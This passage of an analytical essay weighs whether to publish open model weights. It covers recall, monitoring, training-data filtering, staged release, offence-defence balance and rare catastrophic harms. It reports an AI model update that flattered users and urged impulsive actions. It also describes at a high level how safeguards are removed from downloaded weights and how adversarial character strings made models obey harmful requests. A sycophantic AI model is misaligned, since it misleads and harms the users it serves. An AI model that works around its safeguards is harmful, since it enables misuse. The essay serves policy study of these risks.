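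The commentary also relied on the claim that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, which is now harder to defend. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Zhipu, under the name Z.ai, co-wrote the framework in which Tse and colleagues call for stricter limits.

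This reply justifies a delay only while people use the time to test the model or prepare defences. A developer could also cite safety to protect its sales, and a permanent gap would create the dependence that the commentary warns against. Both sides accept testing before release but disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. The commentary would let the developer publish, while Tse and colleagues would leave a wider margin for error.

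## What the developer can no longer do: recall, monitoring and safeguards

When tests of a model are inconclusive, the right amount of caution depends on what the developer can do if the model later proves dangerous. The developer can do very little once people have downloaded the weights.

### Withdrawing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and had noticed a problem by Sunday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

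Before launch, the update's automated test results looked good, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. Because OpenAI could withdraw the update, users had it for only a few days.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that downloads from Hugging Face grew to more than three million a month and that OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could remove the model's refusals or train it to cause harm, and that the company could then no longer add protections or revoke access.

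Governments may still be able to make a published model harder to use. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But this power is much weaker than the ability to restore an old version for every user within a day.

### What waiting is worth

A developer cannot reverse publication, so waiting has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open when new information might change the decision.

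In an invented example, a model will be useful for five years, and publishing its weights adds 10 units of benefit a year compared with keeping it closed. There is a 10% chance the model is dangerous, in which case publication also causes 60 units of harm a year.

If the developer publishes immediately, people gain 50 units of benefit over the five years. The expected harm is 30 units (10% of 300), so the expected net benefit is 20 units.

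Suppose instead that the developer waits a year, learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is safe. There is then a 90% chance of four years of benefit, for an expected value of 36 (0.9 × 40). The developer gives up the first year's benefit but avoids all the harm.

Waiting helps only if the developer learns something. If it waits a year, learns nothing and publishes anyway, the benefit is 40 units and the expected harm is 24. The net benefit is then 16, which is less than it would be if the developer published at once.

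The answer also changes if harm is less likely. With a 1% chance of harm, publishing at once is worth 47 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 39.6. The two plans are equally good when the chance is about 3.8%.

The table adds an imaginary case in which the developer could recall the weights after a year if the model proved dangerous.

| Plan | Value with a 10% chance of danger | Value with a 1% chance of danger |
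|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 | 47 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 36 | 39.6 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish | 16 | 37.6 |
| Publish at once, recall after a year if dangerous | 40 | 49 |

Waiting is worthwhile in this example only because the developer cannot recall the weights. If it could, publishing at once would be the best plan in both columns.

### Replies to the argument for waiting

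Delaying release also permanently loses the 10 units of benefit that people would have had in the first year, and a researcher whose project ends before the weights appear gets nothing from them. For a model that is very unlikely to cause serious harm, this loss makes delay the worse choice, as the 1% column shows.

The developer may also learn less from waiting than it does in the example. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out its Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

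But waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. Suppose a year of testing would expose a dangerous model with probability d and would never flag a safe one as dangerous. With a 10% chance of danger, waiting is then worth 16 + 20d, which is better than publishing at once if d is above 0.2, meaning the tests catch more than one dangerous model in five. This threshold is low because the possible harm is much larger than the benefit.

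Some flaws appear only after many people have used a model, as happened with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded from it that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems that tests miss. This is a reason to offer a model widely as a closed service before releasing its weights, while the developer can still withdraw it, and it weakens the case for a year of laboratory testing. A period of closed service would still miss problems that arise only after people alter the weights.

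A published model can also become less dangerous as defences improve. Suppose that in the example with a 10% chance of danger, better defences would end the harm after two years. Publishing at once is then worth 38, compared with 36 for waiting a year and never publishing the model if it proves dangerous. However, a developer that waited could publish the dangerous model at the start of the third year, when it would no longer do harm, which raises the value of waiting to 39.

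The danger might instead grow. *Open Technical Problems* notes that fairly simple modifications have sometimes raised a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised. A developer may therefore publish a model that looks safe and learn later that outsiders have made it much more capable.

### When withdrawal hurts users

The power to withdraw a model is not always good for its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some of them said they needed more time to move their work to another model, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement that it would remove GPT-4o again.

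OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, though other software could still use it through the API. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some people had grown attached to its eagerness to please, which had been so extreme in the April update that OpenAI withdrew that version. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to recreate the model. If OpenAI had published the weights, these users could have kept the original.

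This permanence is a benefit of releasing weights. A closed developer can provide some of it by giving long notice before retiring a model or by keeping old models available through the API, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-4o. But users then depend on the developer to keep doing so.

### Losing sight of how people use a model

Monitoring helps a company stop misuse as it happens, and it leaves records that may later help investigators connect a crime to an account. There may be no such records when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Tse and colleagues therefore warn that misuse of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to remedy.

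The loss of information also affects later decisions. In the waiting example, the developer learns whether its model is dangerous, but after a real release it may never find out how much harm or good the model did. *Open Technical Problems* points out that this makes it difficult to weigh the harms and benefits of open-weight models, which makes it harder to decide whether to publish the next one.

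Researchers are developing ways to recover some of this information. A developer can give a model's weights a watermark, an identifying trait that outsiders can test for. Researchers can also compare models' weights to work out which descends from which. These tools can help developers enforce licences and help researchers study how models spread. But someone has to find a model before examining it, and a criminal can keep an altered copy private.

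Legitimate users lose less when the developer can no longer monitor use. They can still report problems if they want the developer's help, while people who misuse a model have strong reasons not to reveal it. Legitimate users with private data often prefer not to be monitored.

The difference from closed models can still be smaller than it sounds. Tse and colleagues note that developers of closed models see little of what their customers do with a model's output. For example, a company might see someone ask for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice without knowing whether the invoice is real.

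### Why refusals and filters stop working

A language model acquires most of its knowledge and skills during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Later training teaches it to behave like a helpful assistant and to refuse certain requests. This changes how the model usually uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to. Outside filters also restrict what users receive without removing the model's ability, as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out.

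Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without a filter or retrain it to respond differently. A safeguard can therefore constrain them only if removing it is too difficult or expensive.

Removing the safeguards from a released model has usually been easy so far. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. OpenAI had expected this, and before releasing the model it tested how dangerous a deliberately altered version might be.

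Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that users have also found easy ways to get past the filters of closed services with carefully worded requests. The developer of a closed model can respond by improving the filter or banning the account, so an attacker may have to start again. The developer can do neither once a model has been downloaded, so someone who alters it has to succeed only once.

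### Why harm grows more than benefit

Safeguards exist to block harmful uses, so removing them should increase harm more than benefit. Suppose a closed service's safeguards stop 80% of harmful attempts and mistakenly block 2% of legitimate ones. If the safeguards disappear and nothing else changes, successful harmful uses increase fivefold and successful legitimate uses increase by about 2%, so the amplification factors kH and kB would be 5 and about 1.02.

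These figures are invented, and the gap between the factors depends on how well the safeguards worked. If they stopped only 20% of harmful attempts, removing them would give a kH of 1.25. Some harmful requests look like harmless ones, such as a request to make an email sound more professional. Safeguards do little to prevent this kind of misuse, so people gain little by removing them.

The 2% figure can also understate the benefit, because safeguards block some legitimate users much more often than others. A model that keeps refusing may be almost useless to a security specialist who has to think like an attacker to test a hospital's network, a vaccine researcher who needs to ask how a virus infects cells, or a content moderator who wants it to produce abusive messages to test a filter.

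A closed developer can make exceptions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These exceptions can provide much of the benefit of removing safeguards without removing them for everyone, but they favour people with recognised employers and the time to apply. An independent researcher, or one in a country the developer does not serve, may have no alternative to open weights. Removing safeguards probably increases harm by a larger factor than it increases benefit, but it does help the smaller group of people who cannot get exceptions.

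### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone who has a model's weights to undo a safeguard. One way developers try to increase it is unlearning, which is further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. According to *Open Technical Problems*, inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile retraining, but when other researchers attack the same models, even the best defences last only several hundred steps, each a round of small adjustments to the weights. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

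Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms associated with dangerous biology and, for their strictest version, removed every document containing at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

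O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, to avoid creating a dangerous model. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on one type of test of this knowledge, and on unrelated subjects they did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The team also tried a more selective filter, in which a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

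The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. The effect of filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the other defences.

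### How much protection filtering provides

Ten thousand steps is a large improvement over several hundred, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data were available.

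That condition may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that their research dataset and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. Data on truly dangerous methods might be even harder to assemble because it would require rare expertise. However, only one team needs to succeed, and nobody has yet established how good its data would have to be.

Filtering training data offers weaker protection when the removed data is easy to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged, but most of the effect came from one family of viruses. Training the filtered models on the removed sequences restored almost all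 of the lost performance. This cost no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such material helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and the supplied passages. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. A person who can find the right passage may need little help from a model. A filtered model may also get less from the passage than an unfiltered one would, just as a beginner gets less from a library than an expert does, but *Open Technical Problems* says that researchers have not yet tested this directly in large models.

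### Does filtering improve with scale?

Filtering needs to work on large models, because they cause the most concern, and the early evidence is encouraging. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a document mostly about something else can contain a few sentences of medicine.

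Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This addresses the worry that models lacking knowledge of a subject would be harder to control because they could not recognise what they should refuse.

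In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The resulting model, with about one billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the advantage over filtering alone was only threefold.

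A twentyfold increase in retraining is a large relative gain, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the team used to train the model originally. Glarou and Jaggi also used much smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues and measured recovery differently, so token counts alone can't be used to rank the methods. The largest open-weight models are thousands of times bigger than Glarou and Jaggi's, and a trend among small models may not continue at that size.

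### Knowledge that is both useful and harmful

Filtering is most promising when dangerous knowledge is specialised and easy to separate from other knowledge, but often it isn't. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine production, which requires some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. In cybersecurity the overlap is even harder to avoid, because a model that can find a flaw in a program may help someone either repair or exploit it. *Open Technical Problems* treats the value of filtering for such skills as an open question.

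Experiments have already shown some losses in neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's models did somewhat worse on biology questions than models with filtering alone, although they lost little general knowledge. A filter that removes harmful and useful knowledge together lowers both kH and kB. A developer would then have to decide whether the safer model was still useful enough to people such as vaccine researchers to be worth publishing.

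Filtering also seems better at removing facts than at changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on less toxic data, and found that these models did not consistently resist hostile retraining better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that insulting someone requires no precise knowledge, whereas a technical procedure depends on details that appear in only a few documents.

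Whether filtering works can also depend on how the developer does it. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the data for gpt-oss, but *Open Technical Problems* reports that an evaluation found the filtering ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they selected it, so outsiders cannot easily tell what went wrong.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the possible misuse of alignment methods, warns that data filtering can be used for censorship as well as safety. A government or company could use it to produce models with no information about a historical event or an unwelcome point of view. Because filtering is difficult to undo without the missing data, the censorship could resist tampering just as a safety filter does.

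Roland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid giving everyone the same limited model. During training, they direct most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module, a small group of weights that they can later remove. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Removing a module took away most of the corresponding ability and left the model's other abilities largely intact. In models of up to five billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering.

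A developer could use this method to produce two versions of a model from one training run, publishing the one without the sensitive modules and offering the complete one to approved users through a closed service. However, the team tested the method against only about half a million tokens of retraining, and expects that an attacker with more data or computing power could recover some of the missing ability. Approved users would also lose the privacy and independence that open weights provide for the subjects they need help with.

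### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release can make waiting more informative and reduce its drawbacks, because the developer sees how people use the model while withdrawing it is still possible.

Ordinary use reveals little about what people will do with a model's weights, so before publishing them, a developer could let customers fine-tune the model through a closed service. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that a developer preparing for release would not usually want to restrict the fine-tuning data, because it could learn more by watching what customers try. An attacker could avoid attention by waiting for the weights, but the developer might still discover how easily the model's safeguards fail.

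If approved researchers receive the weights early, some of the benefits of release can begin at once. In the example with a 10% chance of danger, suppose this early access provides 4 of the first year's 10 units of benefit and causes no harm. Waiting to learn whether the model is dangerous would then be worth 40 units instead of 36. But someone could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. A leak would end the experiment early, and the developer could not recall the weights.

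Some technical measures could reduce that risk, but none is ready for general use with the largest models. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, so that nobody else could run the whole model independently. But the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which would slow the model, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could instead tie the model to approved hardware, but many researchers would not have it. It could also encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared, but current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

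OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing smaller versions before the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), testing had revealed some but by no means all of the model's abilities and limitations when the full version came out after eight months. The report also warns that developers who choose the early users can be accused of favouritism and of manipulating public opinion about their product. Outside bodies could reduce this problem by helping to choose the testers and publishing the findings.

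A staged release also needs clear conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Without them, a developer can rush through the stages under commercial pressure or stop permanently before the last one. Özcan and colleagues propose common standards under which more capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Currently, each developer decides alone. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, but within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

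## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to stop misuse, but security teams, vaccine researchers and social networks can use the same weights to protect people. Publication lowers total harm only if this protection prevents more harm than the extra attacks cause.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines the offence-defence balance as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Scholars of war first used the idea to ask how easily one state could seize another's territory. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies it to publication, asking whether a piece of AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. The paper leaves out benefits unrelated to security,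 such as economic growth, so a publication that mainly helps attackers could still be worthwhile.

### What determines who gains more

Publication makes little difference to people who would soon have learned the same thing anyway. Attackers might discover it independently or get it from other attackers. The same applies to defenders; for example, a large social network with its own AI researchers may learn little from a published method for generating text.

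Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to decide. A developer with no influence over its rivals could reply that its own restraint would protect nobody.

People also need to be able to use what is published. They gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to produce it. For weights, this zone covers those who can run a model but could not afford to train one, including small criminal gangs and hospital security teams but probably not the largest intelligence agencies.

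Some knowledge is useful only for attack. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. When a publication does alert defenders to a danger, they benefit only if a solution exists and they can get it to the people who need it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws because software is much easier to fix than locks.

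### Software, biology and faked images

These factors give different results in different fields:

| | Software flaw | Dangerous virus | Faked intimate image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers manage without the publication? | Often, because flaws are common and fairly easy to find | Some states could, but most individuals could not | Some could, with editing skills and time |
| What else do they need? | A way to reach the vulnerable system | A laboratory, materials and practical skill | A photograph and a simple app |
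| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment | Little beyond removing the image afterwards |
| How does the fix spread? | Often through automatic updates | Through manufacture and distribution to many people | Someone must find and remove each copy |

Publication favours defenders most in software. A patch usually removes a flaw completely, and a company can send it to millions of computers at once. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it is often right to publish software flaws, provided the company responsible has had time to prepare a patch.

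In biology, a published method for making a virus helps defenders only if it leads to protection, and some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine after decades of research. Even a successful vaccine takes time to manufacture and distribute. The main obstacle for attackers is the laboratory work, which a model cannot do for them. The difficulty of that work limits how many people could use the method, but it doesn't help defenders once someone has made the virus.

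Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They do not discuss faked intimate images, but the problem is similar. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but companies would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones.

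Detection helps even less with intimate images, because a picture can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake. A website can use a detector to block uploads, but it can't stop people from sharing the image in private messages. The victim may learn about the image only after others have seen it.

A general-purpose model can be useful in several of these fields, so publishing it could help defenders in one and attackers in another. A hospital might use a model to find flaws in its software while someone else uses the same weights to plan work on a virus. The developer cannot publish the weights for only the first use. Filtering the training data therefore makes the most sense in fields like virology, where defenders gain the least from publication.

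### The analogy with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Flaws are more likely to be found when many programmers examine the code, and any of them can propose a fix. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that publishing code helps defenders more than it helps hackers, partly because flaws in software are hard to keep secret anyway.

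This reasoning influenced the debate over GPT-2 in 2019. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the full release of his team's language model by comparing it to security research, where defenders need access to the tools attackers might use. Two students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile.

The analogy partly holds for flaws in the model itself. Outsiders with the weights can test a model in ways its developer did not think of, so they are more likely to find harmful flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is not guaranteed. Seger and colleagues think outside scrutiny is especially useful for complex safety problems, because some abilities emerge only months after release or after someone alters the weights.

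But a flaw in a model is usually harder to fix than one in a program. A programmer can often trace a fault to particular lines of code and rewrite them, while researchers usually cannot tell which of a model's weights cause a given behaviour. Developers can retrain the model, but this rarely fixes the flaw completely. For example, models still struggle to distinguish a user's instructions from malicious ones hidden in a document.

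A fix also does not reach copies people have already downloaded. Many users of open-source software never install updates either, but they usually have a reason to, because the updates protect them. Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a model often removes something its users could do before. Someone who uses an image model to make nude art, or to harass people, has a reason to keep the old version.

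Studying one model can also expose flaws in others. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Attackers could use this method, but the developers of closed models also learned about a weakness they needed to address.

Publishing a program's code helps people repair that program. The biggest difference with a model is that the harm usually happens somewhere else, such as in a hospital's network or a victim's social life, and improving the model does not repair it. The analogy between releasing weights and publishing code is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where a model can find flaws in ordinary software that programmers know how to fix.

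### When both sides gain resources

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that even if publication equally improves attackers' and defenders' ability to find software flaws, the balance between them can change, depending on how capable both sides already were.

In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and the defender is safe from every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of these is:

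A × (N − D) / N

With 10 flaws and equally capable sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Expected number the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Improving the tools for finding flaws helps the attacker at first, because each side tends to find flaws the other misses. Further improvement helps the defender, who eventually finds every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a defensive line and large ones can cover all of it.

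Publishing a model might make the defensive stage arrive sooner. If attackers and defenders use the same model, they are more likely to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender.

This pattern occurs only when defenders can eventually cover every route of attack, which may be impossible for a ship under missile fire. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100, so doubling both sides' missiles always doubles the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future research. If no vaccine or treatment is available for a virus, extra resources may help attackers without ever coming to favour defenders.

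Their software model also rests on two generous assumptions: that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it, and that nobody introduces new ones. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted but patched only 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The same report warns that AI coding assistants can add flaws to widely used software.

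*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, new flaws keep appearing, and each known flaw waits in a queue for a patch while attackers gather around it. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare capacity to patch them. This condition is not needed if attackers gradually lose interest in old flaws, because the expected number then stays finite anyway. An infinite average means that a few flaws stay open long enough to dominate the average, not that attackers exploit every flaw forever.

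In this model, equal improvements to both sides can make defenders worse off. In an invented example, each attacker attracts others at a rate of 3 a month and attackers leave at a rate of 2, so the group grows at a rate of 1. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5, which is fast enough to keep up. If AI doubles the rates of attraction and discovery but attackers leave no faster, the group grows at a rate of 4 while defenders discover flaws at a rate of only 3.

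### Why openness might favour defence

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. He concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. The arguments for defenders include that they outnumber attackers, control the design of their own networks, and can watch what happens there.

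Many of these defenders have little money, so they may gain more than well-funded attackers from a model they can run cheaply. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that defenders cannot safely rely on a few closed developers, partly because of cost and partly because they need to inspect their tools. A government can also cut off foreign defenders' access to a closed model, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats as a risk to national security. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let a security team use its own computers to investigate an attack, without waiting for an outside provider.

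Searching for flaws is already fairly cheap. Pesoli and colleagues examined a campaign by Anthropic, which ran its closed model Mythos Preview a thousand times for less than $20,000 and found several dozen possible flaws. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, each cost at most about $400 to $800 to find, not including the cost of checking it.

Checking reported flaws can cost as much as finding them. In early 2026 Anthropic used a closed model to look for flaws in the Firefox browser and sent its maker, Mozilla, 112 reports, of which 22 described real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking that many reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming each takes an expert half an hour to two hours. Mozilla has staff and automated tests for this, but many other open-source projects are maintained by volunteers. If thousands of people search those projects for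 flaws with an open model, the volunteers could receive far more reports than they can handle.

The argument that publication helps defenders therefore assumes that they lack affordable access and can fix what they find. The second assumption matters a great deal in Commey's model of release policies. Publishing immediately with safeguards was the best policy in 26.8% of cases where extra defenders contributed least to security, and in 60.4% of cases where they contributed most.

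### Why openness might favour attack

The usual argument that attackers gain more is that they need only one way in, while defenders must close them all. Attackers can also tolerate failure. If an AI-written attack fails 99 times out of 100, the attacker can keep trying, but a hospital cannot install a patch that might shut down its computers. Zhang cites early polls of experts that suggest a growing consensus that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AI has traditionally helped defenders work at scale but warns that the newest models could help attackers more.

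Many organisations are slow to apply available security fixes. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Attackers can move much faster. Cosandal and colleagues report that in a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in the printing software PaperCut, an attacker with hundreds of AI agents broke into the first system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 in total.

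Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security has until now been a fairly reasonable gamble for many companies, because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on the most profitable targets. If AI does more of the work, attacks on companies that offer less profit become worthwhile too. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, which favors defenders, may never arrive for these companies, because it depends on defenders investing as much as attackers do.

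The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that attackers who get into a system usually have to take several further steps, and defenders can detect them at each one. Finding one opening may therefore not be enough. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where each side both attacked and defended. The agents' success at breaking in did not differ significantly from their success at defending while keeping their own services running. This suggests that attackers do not automatically have the advantage, but real organisations face delays that the contests left out, such as the need to test a patch before installing it.

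Software flaws are also only one way into a network. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, in which attackers first got in through a software flaw in 20% of cases and by misusing passwords or other credentials in 22%. A model that finds flaws would do little to help or prevent the second kind of attack.

### Giving defenders a head start

Publication adds least to people who would soon have found a substitute anyway, but it can still help attackers more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, publication still adds slightly more to the attackers' expected capability (0.68) than to the defenders' (0.61).

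A developer can try to improve the balance by giving selected defenders the weights before everyone else. This works only if the defenders put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. If defenders have a one-year head start and need five months on average, while attackers need about thirteen, the defenders have roughly a 70% chance of succeeding. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, the chance falls to 11%, and a longer head start would barely improve it. Even a successful head start protects only the systems that the chosen defenders maintain, so a small company that neglects its updates may gain nothing.

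## Rare catastrophes weighed against ordinary gains

Most companies recover from a cyberattack, but a single instance of the worst harms people fear from open weights could kill millions of people. Such a catastrophe would probably not happen in any given year. The benefits are mostly modest, such as a cheaper customer-service system or an easier experiment, but large numbers of people get them every day. Someone who studies ordinary uses of a model will therefore see most of its benefits and perhaps none of its worst harms.

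### Why averages can mislead

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are rare but large enough to make up much of the total. The chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than exponentially as the size grows. Deaths from epidemics are heavy-tailed, since most outbreaks kill few people and a handful kill millions. Adult height is not, because nobody is ten times as tall as average, so measuring a hundred people gives a good estimate of the average.

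Suppose that 1,000 biological attacks had these results:

| Number of attacks | Deaths in each | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The typical attack kills nobody, but the average is about 1,010 deaths because one attack causes 99% of all the deaths. A researcher who picked 100 of these attacks at random would have a 90% chance of missing the worst one. A researcher who missed it would estimate an average of about 10 deaths, a hundredth of the true figure.

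### An estimate for biological weapons

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the harm from releasing dangerous models in a June 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. For open-weight models that could significantly help people with only basic scientific training make biological weapons, Greenblatt estimated 100,000 deaths a year, compared with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards.

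Most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). To reach his figure of 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". Deadlier pandemics or smaller attacks could also make up the difference, but Greenblatt does not break the figure down.

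The expected 100,000 deaths a year is an average over many years. An increase of 0.33 percentage points in the annual chance of a pandemic means one additional pandemic every 300 years on average, and no additional deaths in most years. A reader of the post calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. That would be about 2.4 million people a year at today's population, so Greenblatt's estimate would add roughly 4%.

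Greenblatt valued each life at between $1 million and $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which gives a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a closed service. He doubted it would, so he thought publication would do more harm than good if its only benefits were ordinary ones.

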